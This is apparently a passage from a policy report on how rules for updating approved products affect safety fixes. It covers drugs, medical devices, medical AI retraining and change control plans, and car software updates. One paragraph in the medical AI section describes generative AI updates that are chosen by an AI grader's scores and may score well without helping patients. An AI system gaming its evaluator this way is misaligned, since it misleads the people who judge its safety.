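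French courts faulted Merck because its leaflet did not clearly tell patients that the formula had changed, according to Le Quotidien du Médecin. An appeal court ordered the company to pay €1,000 to each of 3,329 plaintiffs, and France's highest court upheld the judgment in March 2022, as Le Quotidien du Pharmacien reports. A criminal case continued, and in December 2024 investigators placed ANSM, the regulator, under formal investigation for aggravated deception. ANSM was contesting this, according to its *Communiqué Levothyrox* (2025). Merck still imports the old version under another name, and ANSM's *Médicaments à base de lévothyroxine* (2025) says that supplies will last until the end of 2028.

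The affair supports reviewing small changes carefully and warning patients as part of the fix. It also shows that a firm or regulator that improves an old medicine risks lawsuits and public anger, which no tier controls. Either could avoid that risk by leaving in place a fault that patients already live with.

### Patents and the two tenofovir drugs

Firms can also hold back a safer drug for reasons unrelated to the review of updates. Gilead, which sells two HIV drugs that deliver the same antiviral, tenofovir, is accused of doing this. The older drug, TDF, can damage kidneys and bones. The newer one, TAF, works at a lower dose. Because TAF has a different active ingredient, Gilead needed a full new application for it no matter when it launched, and the tiers for updates did not apply.

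The California Supreme Court's opinion in *Gilead Tenofovir Cases* (Groban, 2026) recounts the history of two Gilead drugs, TDF and TAF. The FDA approved TDF in October 2001. Gilead then tested TAF for 14 days in a trial of 30 people, stopped developing it in 2004, resumed in 2010 and won approval in November 2015, two years before its TDF patent expired. Roughly 23,000 plaintiffs (Orrick, *Gilead Sciences Secures Landmark California Supreme Court*, 2026) said they could have avoided injury if Gilead had not delayed. They alleged that Gilead knew TAF was safer, feared it would take sales from TDF, and timed the launch to move patients to a patent-protected drug before cheap copies of TDF arrived.

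Gilead replied that the trial was too small to show that TAF was safer. The company argued that if TAF had looked clearly better, launching it early would have brought in new patients and an extra $1 billion between 2008 and 2013. It said it returned to TAF because people with HIV were living longer, which made bone loss and declining kidney function more important.

Review costs alone do not explain the dates, since Gilead would have needed the same large trials in 2004 as in 2010. The patent may have given Gilead a reason to wait. Suppose an old drug's patent expires in year ten, and a successor would take over its sales without adding any. Launching the successor in year three would bring in nothing extra before the patent expires. Launching it in year nine would still move the same patients to it before generic competition begins, and would postpone the cost of the trials by six years.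 A cheaper review would barely change that calculation. Gilead's account of an ageing patient population could also explain the delay, and the court did not decide which account was true.

On 3 August 2026 the court ruled for Gilead by six votes to one, as Fierce Pharma's *Drugmakers don’t have ‘duty to innovate’, California court rules* reports. The plaintiffs had conceded that TDF was not defective and that the evidence on TAF in 2004 was not enough for approval. The majority reasoned that any harm from the delay depended on trials that might have failed and on later FDA decisions. It also reasoned that a duty to continue development would have forced firms to pay for large trials and might have distorted their research. Gibson Dunn's *California Supreme Court Rejects a “Duty to Innovate” for Drug Manufacturers* notes that the reasoning relies heavily on how little testing TAF had undergone.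 The ruling gives less protection to a firm that has finished testing a safer version, or won approval for it, and then keeps it off the market.

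## Medical devices in the United States: new devices, modified devices and recalls

The FDA also regulates medical devices, and its rules for changing them depend on how risky the device is. A firm that alters a moderate-risk device may need a new clearance, much as it would for a new device. Changes to a high-risk device usually get far less review than the original device did.

Most moderate-risk devices reach the market under section 510(k) of the Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act. A firm must show that its device is "substantially equivalent" to a predicate, a similar device already legally on sale. Laboratory tests often suffice. Congress created this system in 1976 and let existing devices stay on sale. As a result, many chains of predicates begin with products that nobody reviewed.

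High-risk devices, such as pacemakers, need premarket approval. The firm must show that the device itself is safe and effective, normally with clinical data. Few firms take this route. *How Does Medical Device Regulation Perform* cites official figures showing that the FDA evaluated 13,199 submissions for lower-risk devices under 510(k) and 217 original applications for premarket approval from 2003 to 2007. The fee in fiscal 2026 was about $26,000 for a 510(k) submission and $579,000 for a premarket approval application.

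### Changing a cleared device

A firm needs a new clearance before selling a changed device if the change "could significantly affect the safety or effectiveness of the device" or is a major change to the intended use. FDA's *Deciding When to Submit a 510(k) for a Change* (2017) explains how to apply this rule. The firm itself assesses the risks and decides whether to file a new 510(k). If it decides not to, it records its reasons in what the industry calls a letter to file and keeps them for inspectors.

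A change that makes a device much safer meets the test for needing a new clearance, just as one that makes it more dangerous does. The first question in the FDA's flowchart is whether the firm intends the change to improve safety significantly, for example by reducing a known risk. If so, the firm probably needs a new clearance, whatever the answers to the later questions. Safety fixes are therefore among the updates most likely to trigger review. This is reasonable, since a change powerful enough to prevent injuries could also cause them, but it gives firms a reason to leave a fault alone or to describe the fix as minor.

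The review is fairly light, however. A firm changing its own device can often use the shorter route described in FDA's *The Special 510(k) Program* (2019). The FDA aims to decide these submissions within 30 days, compared with 90 days of review time for an ordinary 510(k), and the fee is the same. A fix is therefore no more expensive to review than a successor and is often reviewed faster, so the rule gives the firm no reason to prefer a successor.

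The FDA also tells firms to compare each changed device with the version the agency last cleared, so that a series of small updates cannot escape review. But each newly cleared version becomes the baseline for the next comparison, so a device can still change a lot over several clearances. Firms have a reason to include several changes in one filing, since a single fee covers them all.

The FDA tried to revise its guidance in 2011. Manufacturers said the new version would vastly increase the number of filings, and in 2012 Congress took the unusual step of withdrawing it, according to the law firm Sidley (2017). The 2017 guidance largely kept the older policy.

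Firms that wrongly decide a change needs no new submission can face a public warning and a long wait for clearance. *A note too far* (2026), by Innolitics, a consultancy that prepares 510(k) filings, counts 64 warning letters since 2021 in which the FDA objected to changes made without one. ICU Medical received one over updates to infusion pump software, some of which were corrections made after reports of harm. The heart-monitor maker iRhythm, whose letter also covered its marketing, needed 17 months to get its accumulated changes cleared. But Innolitics estimates that firms write tens of thousands of letters to file each year, so the chance of a public warning over any one of them is well below one in a thousand. Inspections may also come years after a change. Nihon Kohden added a button for silencing alarms to a patient monitor in 2022, and the FDA did not inspect the decision until 2026.

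### Fixing a recalled device

A medical device recall can mean correcting a product where it is used as well as removing it. The FDA treats a change to a device as a recall if it remedies a violation of the law. FDA's *Distinguishing Medical Device Recalls from Medical Device Enhancements* (2014) gives the example of a test that should detect 95% of cases. If the test's sensitivity has slipped to 90%, restoring it to 95% is a recall, but if the test works as promised, raising its sensitivity to 98% is an enhancement.

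A firm that only restores a device to its original specification needs no new 510(k). If the fix changes the design, the firm probably needs one. Separate reviews of the recall and the new device could delay repairs, so FDA's *510(k) Requirements During Firm-Initiated Recalls* (1995) has officials assess the proposed fix during the recall. If they find it adequate, the firm files a short 510(k) and can start repairs before the FDA clears it. If the fix needs extensive testing, the firm must wait for clearance.

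The shortcut covers only true recalls, and only if the firm consults the FDA before making the fix. As a result, a firm may be able to repair an unlawful device immediately but has to wait for clearance to make a lawful one significantly safer.

The Philips recall of breathing machines suggests that factors other than review can delay a fix. Sound-proofing foam inside the machines could crumble, and patients could inhale the particles. FDA inspectors later concluded that Philips had known of the problem since at least 2015. The company launched a successor with different foam in spring 2021 and recalled millions of older machines that June. The FDA authorised a repair for one major model about eleven weeks later. Review may have slowed the repair by weeks, but it cannot explain the years before the recall. *Medical Device Recalls* (2025), a report by Congress's auditors, the GAO, notes that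 the FDA has received more than 500 reports of deaths associated with the recalled machines, though such reports do not establish the cause.

### Security patches

The FDA has told manufacturers since 2005 that they can usually patch security holes without its permission. According to RAPS, a professional society for regulatory staff, the FDA's 2016 draft on software changes treated an update as minor if it only strengthened security and did not affect the rest of the device. The final version, *Deciding When to Submit a 510(k) for a Software Change* (2017), kept that approach. The agency has also published a fact sheet rebutting the belief that manufacturers need its approval for every patch. That belief was evidently common, and it could delay patches that don't need approval.

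Many devices go unpatched. Microsoft released a patch for supported versions of Windows two months before the WannaCry attack of May 2017, but the attack still infected 1,220 pieces of diagnostic equipment in England's health service, about 1% of the total. Hospitals often cannot patch such equipment themselves until its maker has tested the update. The FDA's rules did not apply in England, so FDA review cannot explain those delays.

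A patch can also carry a risk that makes doctors hesitate. In August 2016, security researchers working with an investment firm said that hackers could attack St. Jude Medical's heart devices. A year later the FDA approved an update from Abbott, which by then made the devices, for about 465,000 pacemakers in the United States. Patients had to visit a clinic to get the update, and it had an estimated 0.003% chance of disabling a pacemaker, or about 14 devices if every patient got it. Nobody had reported an attack on a patient, so a doctor could reasonably advise some patients to wait.

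Since March 2023, a firm seeking clearance or approval for a connected device has also had to show how it will find and patch security holes. This requirement covers modified devices that need a new submission but not old devices left unchanged, a mild form of legacy exemption. It makes updates to an old device more expensive if they need a submission, but it does not discourage simple security patches, which don't need one.

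### Successors and their predicates

The 510(k) route makes a successor easier to bring to market than a device with no predecessor, because a firm can cite its own earlier product as the predicate. That product may have been cleared the same way. *The regulatory ancestral network of surgical meshes* identifies 11 meshes with more than 100 descendants each. Two of them were on sale before 1976, including Mersilene, which has 183 descendants. The FDA's public database contained no clinical data for any of the 11. Software can also be cleared by citing a predicate. According to *FDA-cleared artificial intelligence and machine learning-based medical devices* (2023), more than a third of the AI devices cleared between 2019 and 2021 descended from a predicate that did not use AI.

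A firm can cite a recalled device as a predicate. The law rules out a predicate only if the FDA forced it off the market or a court found it unlawful, and the GAO reports that all 3,934 recalls in fiscal years 2020 to 2024 were voluntary.

Kadakia and colleagues (2023), in *Use of Recalled Devices in New Device Authorizations*, studied all 156 cleared devices that had a Class I recall, the most serious kind, between 2017 and 2021. They could identify predicates for 127 of these, and 56 of the 127 (44%) had used a predicate with a Class I recall of its own. Of the recalled devices, 104 had served as predicates for 265 newer ones. Devices that relied on a recalled predicate were 6.4 times as likely as matched devices without one to have a Class I recall later (95% confidence interval 3.6 to 11.4).

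The 44% figure comes from a sample of recalled devices, so it does not describe cleared devices in general. *Association Between Regulatory Submission Characteristics and Recalls of Medical Devices* (Everhart et al., 2023) covers a much wider sample of 35,176 devices cleared between 2003 and 2018. Firms had recalled 11.4% of them by the end of 2020. The study counted both Class I and Class II recalls of predicates, but only those still open. About 6% of devices cited a predicate with such a recall. Devices whose predicates had three or more open recalls were 9.3 percentage points more likely to be recalled (interval 2.8 to 15.8).

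Only 0.8% of the sample, about 280 devices, fell into that last group. Even if the bad predicates caused the whole difference, they would account for about 26 of the 4,007 recalls. Everhart and colleagues also found that a device was slightly less likely to be recalled when its newest predicate was older, which does not fit the idea that old clearances are the main danger.

Neither study shows that a recalled predicate causes later faults. New infusion pumps, for example, mostly cite earlier infusion pumps as predicates, and a type of device that is hard to make safely will have many recalls in every generation. A firm that corrects a recalled device by building a successor will also naturally cite the recalled device as its predicate. A ban on recalled predicates would hinder some successors that fix faults. Requiring the firm to show that it had corrected the known fault would do less harm.

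Joseph Ross, one of the researchers in the Kadakia study, said that closing the loophole would take an act of Congress (Medical Xpress, 2023). Pinar Karaca-Mandic, who worked on the Everhart study, defended the 510(k) route, saying that it "energizes innovation and competition" but needs more guidance (*Certain 510(k) medical device characteristics are associated with recalls*, Medical Xpress, 2023). In 2023, the FDA proposed draft guidance advising firms to avoid predicates that have unresolved safety problems.

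### Supplements to high-risk approvals

A firm that wants to change a device with premarket approval normally files a supplement to the original application. The type of supplement depends mainly on the evidence needed to support the change, according to FDA's *PMA Supplements and Amendments*.

| Type of supplement | Typical change | When the firm may sell the changed device |
|---|---|---|
| Panel-track | New use or significant redesign, with substantial clinical data | After approval |
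| 180-day | Significant change to materials, design or software | After approval |
| Real-time | Minor change to design, software or labelling | After approval |
| Special | Stronger warning or extra quality test | Once the FDA confirms that the change qualifies |
| 30-day notice | New manufacturing method | After 30 days, unless the FDA objects |

As with drugs, a firm can strengthen a warning quickly but must wait for approval before correcting a design. But a supplement to an existing approval is much less demanding than a new application. Most 180-day supplements require only new laboratory or animal tests, because the original clinical data should still apply, and the fee is 15% of that for a full application. The FDA can require a new application if the change amounts to a new generation of the device, but a firm can change a device substantially before reaching that point.

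In a 2014 *JAMA* study, Rome, Kramer and Kesselheim found that the FDA had approved 77 original applications for pacemakers and similar heart implants between 1979 and 2012, and 5,829 supplements to them. The median application had 50 supplements. Many of the supplements covered manufacturing, but about half changed the device's design or materials. Among 64 of the 180-day supplements approved between 2010 and 2012, only 15 included new data from patients.

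The clinical data that firms do supply can be limited. In a 2017 *JAMA* paper, Zheng, Dhruva and Redberg examined 83 clinical studies supporting panel-track supplements from 2006 to 2015. Fewer than half of the studies were randomized. The median number of patients was 185, and the median follow-up was about six months.

### The Sprint Fidelis and Riata leads

An implanted defibrillator corrects dangerous heart rhythms by sending shocks through a wire called a lead. In 2004 the FDA approved Medtronic's Sprint Fidelis, a thinner lead than earlier ones, as a supplement to a 1993 approval. Medtronic had not tested the new lead in a clinical trial. It fractured more often than older leads, which could give patients painful, needless shocks or prevent a shock they needed. Medtronic stopped selling it in October 2007, after doctors had implanted about 268,000 worldwide. Most patients kept theirs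 because removing a lead is dangerous.

An ordinary trial would probably have missed the fault in the Sprint Fidelis leads, although critics of supplements often cite this case. According to Medtronic's 2007 figures, 2.3% of the leads had failed within 30 months, against 0.9% of an older model. A trial would have needed about 1,250 patients in each group, followed for 30 months, to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference. A six-month study of 185 patients would have found about one failure on average. A register that tracked every implanted lead would have been more likely to reveal the problem, and Medtronic could have started one without delaying the launch.

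St. Jude Medical's Riata leads, which the FDA also approved through a supplement, had a fault that took longer to appear. The wires inside could wear through their silicone insulation, sometimes years after the operation, so a trial of any normal length would have ended too early to find the problem. St. Jude recalled the leads in 2011, when about 79,000 Americans still had one.

There is little good evidence on whether supplements raise the risk of recall. Dubin, Simon and colleagues (2021), in *Risk of Recall Among Medical Devices*, reviewed 28,556 devices. At any given time after authorisation, a device with premarket approval was 2.7 times as likely to be recalled as one with 510(k) clearance. For high-risk recalls the ratio was 7.3. Much of that gap must reflect the devices themselves, because a fault in a heart implant is more dangerous than one in a thermometer. Counting each device's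 supplements would not show whether they raise the risk either. A firm with a faulty device files more supplements to fix it, so supplements and recalls would rise together even if the supplements made devices safer.

Supplements also bring improvements to patients sooner. The median application has 50 supplements, and requiring a trial for each would have delayed longer-lasting batteries and more reliable circuits for years. Many firms would not have made these improvements. St. Jude used a supplement to add a tougher coating to its leads in 2006, and Abbott's pacemaker patch also needed one.

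When the FDA approves a better version of a device, the firm does not have to stop selling the old one. St. Jude went on selling Riata leads without the coating until the end of 2010. Guidant corrected a fault in 2002 that could make one of its defibrillators short-circuit, but it kept selling uncorrected units from stock and told the FDA in an annual report that the change did not affect safety. Doctors learned of the fault in 2005, after a 21-year-old patient died. Guidant later pleaded guilty to criminal charges over its reports on this and another defibrillator, and paid $296 million.

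Court rulings have given makers of high-risk devices less financial reason to fix a fault than makers of moderate-risk ones. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the Supreme Court held that premarket approval, which is meant for high-risk devices, bars most state lawsuits over a device's design or warnings. Makers of moderate-risk devices cleared through the 510(k) process have no such general protection, so they face a greater risk of lawsuits from patients if they know of a fault and do nothing.

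## Medical AI software: retraining and pre-approved changes

An AI model that reads medical images can become less accurate even though nobody has changed it. It works best on patients and images that resemble the past cases it was trained on, but hospitals buy new scanners, adjust the settings on old ones and treat different kinds of patient. González, Fuchs and colleagues explain in *Regulating radiology AI medical devices that evolve in their lifecycle* (2024) that radiologists can adapt to these shifts but a finished model cannot. A model can also do badly from its first day at an unfamiliar hospital. In *Regulating AI Adaptation* (2024), Wu, Wu and colleagues cite Epic's widely used program for predicting sepsis, which performed much worse at a new hospital than initial reports suggested.

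The usual remedy is retraining, in which the developer trains the model further on newer or local cases. Most AI devices in the United States reach the market through the 510(k) route. Retraining can change the model's answer on any image, so the firm usually needs a new clearance. The FDA has therefore cleared "locked" models, which stay the same after clearance. A firm can leave a locked model unchanged without any review. If it retrains the model, the new submission brings most of the regulatory burden of the original, according to Wu and colleagues.

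### How often firms retrain

FDA records make updates hard to count because each clearance has its own entry and the same firm may appear under several names. Wu and colleagues began with the 521 approvals on the FDA's list of AI devices in October 2022. They added 46 approvals, granted by July 2023, that cited a device on the list as a predicate. They counted an approval as an update if the device and its predicate had the same manufacturer, both used AI, and the FDA put them in the same product category. Under this rule, the 567 approvals covered 416 devices.

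Firms had updated 101 of the 416 devices (24%) at least once, but only six (1.4%) reported retraining the model on new data.

| Change reported to the FDA | Devices |
|---|---|
| New or additional prediction task | 55 |
| Software or hardware unrelated to the model | 37 |
| Change to the model, not specified | 22 |
| New type of input | 21 |
| Different model design | 13 |
| Retraining on new data | 6 |
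| New group of patients | 5 |

Some devices appear in more than one row. The most common change was a new function. FractureDetect, for example, at first detected wrist fractures, and its maker later extended it to ankles, elbows and other parts of the body. Wu and colleagues regard most of the reported updates as effectively new devices, which would make them successors.

The median time between approvals was 17 months, with a range of 3.5 months to about six years. Many devices on the list were too new to have had an update, so Wu and colleagues also estimated the chance of an update by device age. They put it at about 20% within two years and 35% within seven. The estimated share of devices retrained levelled off at 1.7%. The six firms that retrained gave few details in the FDA's public summaries, and only three disclosed how much data they had used.

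### Why so few?

Firms reported new functions nine times as often as retraining. The review rules alone cannot explain the difference, because both kinds of change need a clearance. Wu and colleagues think firms have a much stronger economic incentive to add functions than to retrain.

Review can still discourage retraining, because a fixed cost is most likely to deter the changes that earn least. Suppose getting any change cleared costs a firm 3, and that after development costs a new function would earn 10 and retraining would earn 2. The firm seeks clearance for the new function and drops the retraining, although it would do both if clearance were free. Some patients may have needed the retraining more than anyone needed the new function.

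Retraining is also expensive even before regulatory review, because the firm needs new images, experts to label them and computing power. Privacy law may prevent it from keeping the original training data. Wu and colleagues add that few AI devices are in wide use and that payment arrangements are undeveloped, so many firms lack the income for regular maintenance. Demand for retraining may also be weak. The FDA does not require makers of 510(k) devices to track performance after sale, and González and colleagues note that no rule assigns responsibility for noticing when a model has become unreliable. A hospital will complain if the software crashes, but it may never find out that the software now misses a few more cases. Many products had also been on sale for only a few years, so some firms may not yet have had a reason to retrain.

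The number of retrained devices is probably higher than six. Wu and colleagues point out that some firms reported unspecified improvements or a new patient group, either of which could have involved retraining. If all of those devices had been retrained, the total would be at most 33, or 8%. Firms may also have documented small changes in a letter to file, which the public database does not include.

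AI devices therefore seem to follow the pattern in which leaving a product alone costs the firm least. There is good evidence that firms rarely report retraining, but much weaker evidence that review is the reason, because Wu and colleagues had no comparable group of devices that firms could retrain freely.

The market has grown a great deal since that count. *AI Innovation and Firm Performance in the Medical Device Industry* (2026) reports that the FDA's list held 1,247 AI devices when researchers retrieved it in December 2025, and that about 94% had come through the 510(k) route. *Vibe Medicine* (2026) reports more than 1,400 at the end of that year. Neither count covers retraining, and nobody appears to have repeated Wu and colleagues' work on the larger list.

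### What retraining did at three hospitals

Wu and colleagues also tested whether retraining helps. They trained three models to detect pneumothorax, a collapsed lung, on chest X-rays. Each model was trained on X-rays from one hospital, either Stanford Health Care in California, Beth Israel Deaconess in Boston or the National Institutes of Health (NIH) hospital in Maryland. They tested each model on X-rays from the other two hospitals, retrained it on 5,000 images from one of those two, and tested it again on X-rays from that hospital and the original one.

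The scores below measure how well a model separates X-rays that show a collapsed lung from those that do not. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

| First trained at | Retrained on images from | Score at the new hospital | Score at the original hospital |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stanford | Boston | 0.830 → 0.867 | 0.853 → 0.688 |
| Stanford | NIH | 0.823 → 0.835 | 0.853 → 0.632 |
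| Boston | Stanford | 0.799 → 0.821 | 0.878 → 0.717 |
| Boston | NIH | 0.782 → 0.850 | 0.878 → 0.610 |
| NIH | Stanford | 0.727 → 0.809 | 0.835 → 0.739 |
| NIH | Boston | 0.645 → 0.883 | 0.835 → 0.691 |

In all six cases, retraining raised the score at the new hospital and lowered it at the original one. The average gain was 0.075, though the smallest gain was not statistically significant, and the average loss was 0.176. The gain was larger than the loss only when the NIH model was retrained on Boston images, so a firm that sent the retrained model to every customer would usually have done more harm than good.

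The loss was this large partly because Wu and colleagues retrained only on images from the new hospital. A model trained that way tends to forget what it learned earlier, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. González and colleagues report that developers have had success mixing some of the old cases into the new training data, though this works only if the firm still has them. A firm could also keep a separate version for each hospital, which Wu and colleagues want regulators to allow.

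The experiment covers only one condition and one type of model, but it is still a good argument for some review of retraining, because a firm that tested its model only at the new hospital would have seen only improvement.

### How a change control plan works

The FDA has tried to make retraining easier through change control plans, which resemble the protocols that drug firms can file for manufacturing changes. The agency proposed them for AI devices in 2019, and Congress gave them a legal basis in December 2022. The first final guidance was *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024), and the FDA issued the current edition in August 2025. The plan has the same three parts in both editions. The firm submits it with the device application, and the FDA reviews them together.

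The plan first describes the planned changes. The FDA recommends limiting their number and making each specific enough to test. A firm might propose to retrain on new data from the same kind of patient, accept images from other makes of scanner, or improve performance for a patient group already covered by the approved use. The plan also states how often the firm expects to update the software, whether updates will install automatically, and whether every hospital will get the same version. Wu and colleagues wrote that the 510(k) rules did not allow retraining for a single site, but the guidance now provides for it.

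The firm next describes how it will make and test each change, including how it will collect new cases, how it will keep test cases separate from training cases, and what will prompt it to retrain. It sets the pass mark before testing. The FDA expects the firm to compare each new version with both the original device and the latest version. If a version fails, the firm must record the failure and not release it, although it may test again if it shows that the cause was unrelated to the plan. The firm also describes how it will tell users about an update and monitor performance afterwards.

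The last part is an impact assessment. The firm weighs the benefits and risks of each change individually, then considers how the changes interact and what their combined effect is.

One of the FDA's hypothetical examples is software that monitors intensive-care patients and sounds an alarm when they become unstable. The manufacturer plans to retrain it to reduce false alarms without missing many more emergencies. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the original catches 90% of emergencies and the plan allows a loss of 2 percentage points. If tests show that the new version gives fewer false alarms and still catches more than 88% of emergencies, the manufacturer can install it and keep the results in its own records. Brown and Szewczyk (2025) explain in *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* that the manufacturer needs no new marketing application for a change the plan covers.

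Other changes to the same software would fall outside the plan. If the firm found that the retrained model could also predict instability before it began, it would need a new clearance to advertise that. In other examples, the FDA requires a new submission for a skin-lesion program that switches to a heat-sensing camera or goes directly to patients. A firm also needs a new submission if it makes a planned change but tests it against a different standard from the one in the plan. A significant change that departs from the plan can make the device illegal to sell. Revising the plan normally requires review as well.

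These limits matter for safety fixes because a firm cannot easily describe in advance how it will fix a fault that nobody has found yet. Many safety fixes will therefore still go through the ordinary rules. A firm can plan for declining accuracy, since it knows that patients and scanners will change.

A plan spares the firm the fee and the wait for each update, but the firm still has to pay for data, labels and tests, which Wu and colleagues expected to remain a serious obstacle. If FDA review made up half of the fixed cost of an update, the square-root formula for saving up fixes implies that removing it would shorten the interval between updates from 17 months to about 12.

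### How many devices have a plan

Of the 168 AI devices that the FDA authorised in 2024, 28 (17%) had a change control plan, according to *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration*. Fifteen of the 28 were in radiology. The FDA had published only draft guidance on these plans for most of that year, so the share may have risen since. Some firms with a plan may not have used it.

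At least one firm has retrained its medical AI software under a plan for changes that the FDA had already authorised. The software, Fibresolve, helps diagnose idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that scars the lungs. *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* describes how Fibresolve's developers retrained it without a new submission. They had to show that the new version met the same targets for overall accuracy as the original and was not meaningfully worse than the previous version for particular groups of patients.

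Wu and colleagues' count of clearances does not include updates like this one. As pre-approved change plans spread, researchers who rely on clearances will miss more retraining. The FDA recommends that firms describe each update in the device's labelling, which would be a better source if firms did so consistently.

Other countries may follow the American approach. In August 2026 the International Medical Device Regulators Forum finalised a document on how regulators can adopt change control plans, as RAPS reports in *IMDRF details key principles for regulators to adopt PCCPs*. The EU's AI Act also makes an exception for changes that a provider has planned in advance.

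### How small changes can add up to a worse product

Making updates easier to approve carries a risk that drug researchers call bio-creep. A trial may test only whether a new drug is not much worse than the current one. If each drug that passes becomes the standard for the next, a series of drugs can all pass even though each is slightly worse than the last. Feng, Emerson and Simon (2019) examined this risk for medical AI software in *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device*, soon after the FDA proposed its plans.

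Feng and colleagues applied this to software that classifies patients as having a disease or not. They measured sensitivity, the share of sick patients the software catches, and specificity, the share of healthy patients it correctly clears. Under their test, a new version is acceptable if neither figure falls by more than 5 points and at least one improves.

Suppose a device starts at 80% on both measures. Each update lowers one by 2.5 points and raises the other by 1.25, and the firm alternates which one it lowers.

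| Version | Sensitivity | Specificity | Compared with the previous version | Compared with the original |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 80% | 80% | | |
| 1 | 77.5% | 81.25% | Pass | Pass |
| 2 | 78.75% | 78.75% | Pass | Fail |
| 4 | 77.5% | 77.5% | Pass | Fail |
| 10 | 73.75% | 73.75% | Pass | Fail |

When the firm compares each version only with the previous one, every version passes. But by the tenth version, the device is worse than the original on both measures by more than the test allows in a single update.

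Feng and colleagues simulated a firm that kept proposing updates of this kind. When each update only had to pass a comparison with the last approved version, average sensitivity fell from 78.8% to 71.5%, so the final version would miss 73 more of every 1,000 sick patients than the original. Specificity fell by almost as much.

Comparing each version only with the original prevented most of that decline, but it failed in a second simulation, where the proposed versions improved for a while and then alternately worsened and improved. Because the original performed poorly, later versions could lose much of the improvement and still pass. The device finished at about 75% on both measures, compared with 80% under stricter policies.

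If the plan followed the FDA's advice to compare each new version with both the original and the previous version, it would catch the decline in the table at version 2. But this test would not fully protect improvements. A device that had risen from 80% to 85% on both measures could slip back towards 80% in small steps, since each version would be close to the previous one and still better than the original.

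The stricter of the two policies that Feng and colleagues propose closes this gap by comparing each new version with every version approved so far. It also limits how many bad updates are approved by chance. If a test wrongly passes a bad update 5% of the time, a firm that submits 20 bad updates has a 64% chance of getting at least one through, assuming the tests are independent. The policy therefore sets an allowance for errors, and each proposal uses up some of it. The firm gets that amount back after a set period. In the simulations, the allowance limited the expected number of bad approvals to 0.2 in any 15 rounds.

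Their other policy is looser and suits a regulator who will accept occasional dips if the device improves overall. A firm can earn a larger allowance by proving that a new version is better than the last one. Without this requirement, a firm could collect approvals by switching back and forth between two equally good models.

Both policies kept sensitivity and specificity at about 78% in the simulation of steady decline. Their drawback appeared when the firm proposed large, real improvements every round. Sensitivity then averaged 75.3% over the whole simulation under the stricter policy, compared with 79% if the firm could release every update immediately and 68.2% if it could release none.

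These results come from simulated firms, some of which Feng and colleagues designed to propose bad updates. Real firms have little reason to make a product worse on purpose, but they might do it by accident, for example by simplifying a model to make it cheaper or by fitting it too closely to its training data. Since only six of 416 devices reported retraining, bio-creep has probably done little harm so far, but it will matter more if change control plans succeed.

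A more serious limitation is that both policies depend on patients and hospitals staying much the same. When Feng and colleagues simulated conditions in which the better version at one time was the worse one later, the stricter policy had an average sensitivity of 68.7%, against 71.2% for leaving the device alone. Such drift is one of the main reasons for retraining, so the safeguard works least well when firms most need it. *Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings* (2020) looks for methods that still work when the data change. As a simpler precaution, Feng and colleagues suggest that experts review the whole device every couple of years and that the firm use automatic tests in between.

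Generative AI devices are even harder to test because a device that writes free text has no single sensitivity figure, and developers often use a second AI model to grade its answers. If they choose updates by those grades, they may get a version that scores well with the grader but is no better for patients. In August 2026 the FDA published a discussion paper on generative AI devices and asked for comments on how to evaluate them before sale and monitor them afterwards. According to *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (2026), the FDA paper raises the possibility of repeating benchmark tests after a device changes, but does not specify the evidence needed for an update chosen by an AI grader. The researchers propose that firms have such updates evaluated independently in clinical use, even when a change control plan already covers them.

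## Cars: cybersecurity rules, software updates and driver assistance

Carmakers change their products after sale far more often than makers of medical AI do, because they can send new software to a car over the internet. Some of these updates alter functions that a public authority has already approved, such as steering. Regulators in Europe, the United States and China treat such updates differently, and a European rule has led carmakers to stop selling several older car models.

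In the EU, a new car model needs type approval. A national authority, chosen by the maker, assesses the design before sale, and its approval covers every car built to that design in all 27 member states. The maker also needs approvals for individual systems such as brakes and lights, many of them under technical regulations that governments agree at the United Nations. An approval has no fixed end date, but it lapses if a new requirement becomes compulsory for all new cars and the design does not meet it. A maker therefore cannot keep selling an old design indefinitely just by leaving it unchanged.

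UN Regulation 155 covers cybersecurity and UN Regulation 156 covers software updates. Under both, officials examine the firm as well as the car. Britain's approval authority, the VCA, assesses the firm's management systems and interviews its staff, according to its *Cyber Security and Software Updating*. For Regulation 155, the firm must show that it has looked for ways to attack each car model and has protected against them, and that it will keep watching for new threats after sale. For Regulation 156, it must show that it can work out what each update affects, deliver the update securely and keep records. A certificate for either management system lasts up to three years.

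### When an update needs new approval

Before sending an update, the carmaker checks whether it would change any function that an approval covers, or add one that the authority has not assessed. If it would do neither, the carmaker records why and sends the update. The authority can inspect those records later, much as the FDA can inspect a medical device maker's letters to file.

If an update affects an approved function, the maker takes it to the authority that granted the approval. The outcome depends on how much the update changes.

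| What the authority finds | What the maker needs |
|---|---|
| The existing approval still covers the car as it is | No amendment |
| Recorded details change, but no test needs repeating | A revision of the approval |
| New tests are necessary, or the certificate itself changes | An extension of the approval |
| The change is too large for an extension | A new approval |

An extension requires evidence on the changed function only, so updating an approved car is much easier than getting a new model approved. Aircraft makers have the same advantage when they amend a certificate. But an update to an approved function still costs more than doing nothing, and Regulation 156 has no faster route for safety fixes. (EU law does separately require a maker to act at once if its cars pose a serious risk.)

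The start dates of Regulation 156 give carmakers a small reason not to update older models. According to VCA, the regulation has applied to all new types since July 2024. It did not apply to new cars of older types until July 2026, and it covers them only if the maker sends out updates that affect approved characteristics after the cars are registered. A maker that never sends such updates for an old model can therefore avoid the rule for that model. This probably matters little to a large carmaker, which needs the management system for its newer models anyway.

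### The 2024 withdrawals

Regulation 155 applied to new types from July 2022 and to nearly all new cars from July 2024, with two more years for existing models built in small series. Older designs were thus temporarily exempt, and several makers dropped models when the exemption ended.

*Volkswagen and Porsche are killing old models* (Hogg, 2024) lists the Volkswagen Up, a small car launched 12 years earlier, the Volkswagen Transporter T6.1 van, and Porsche's 718 Cayman and Boxster sports cars as models being discontinued, reportedly because reconfiguring them would cost too much. Thomas Schäfer, the head of the Volkswagen brand, gave the same reason for the Up, telling German media that it would have needed an entirely new electronic architecture. Porsche officially gave the cybersecurity rule as its reason for ending EU sales of the petrol-engined Macan, one of its best-selling models.

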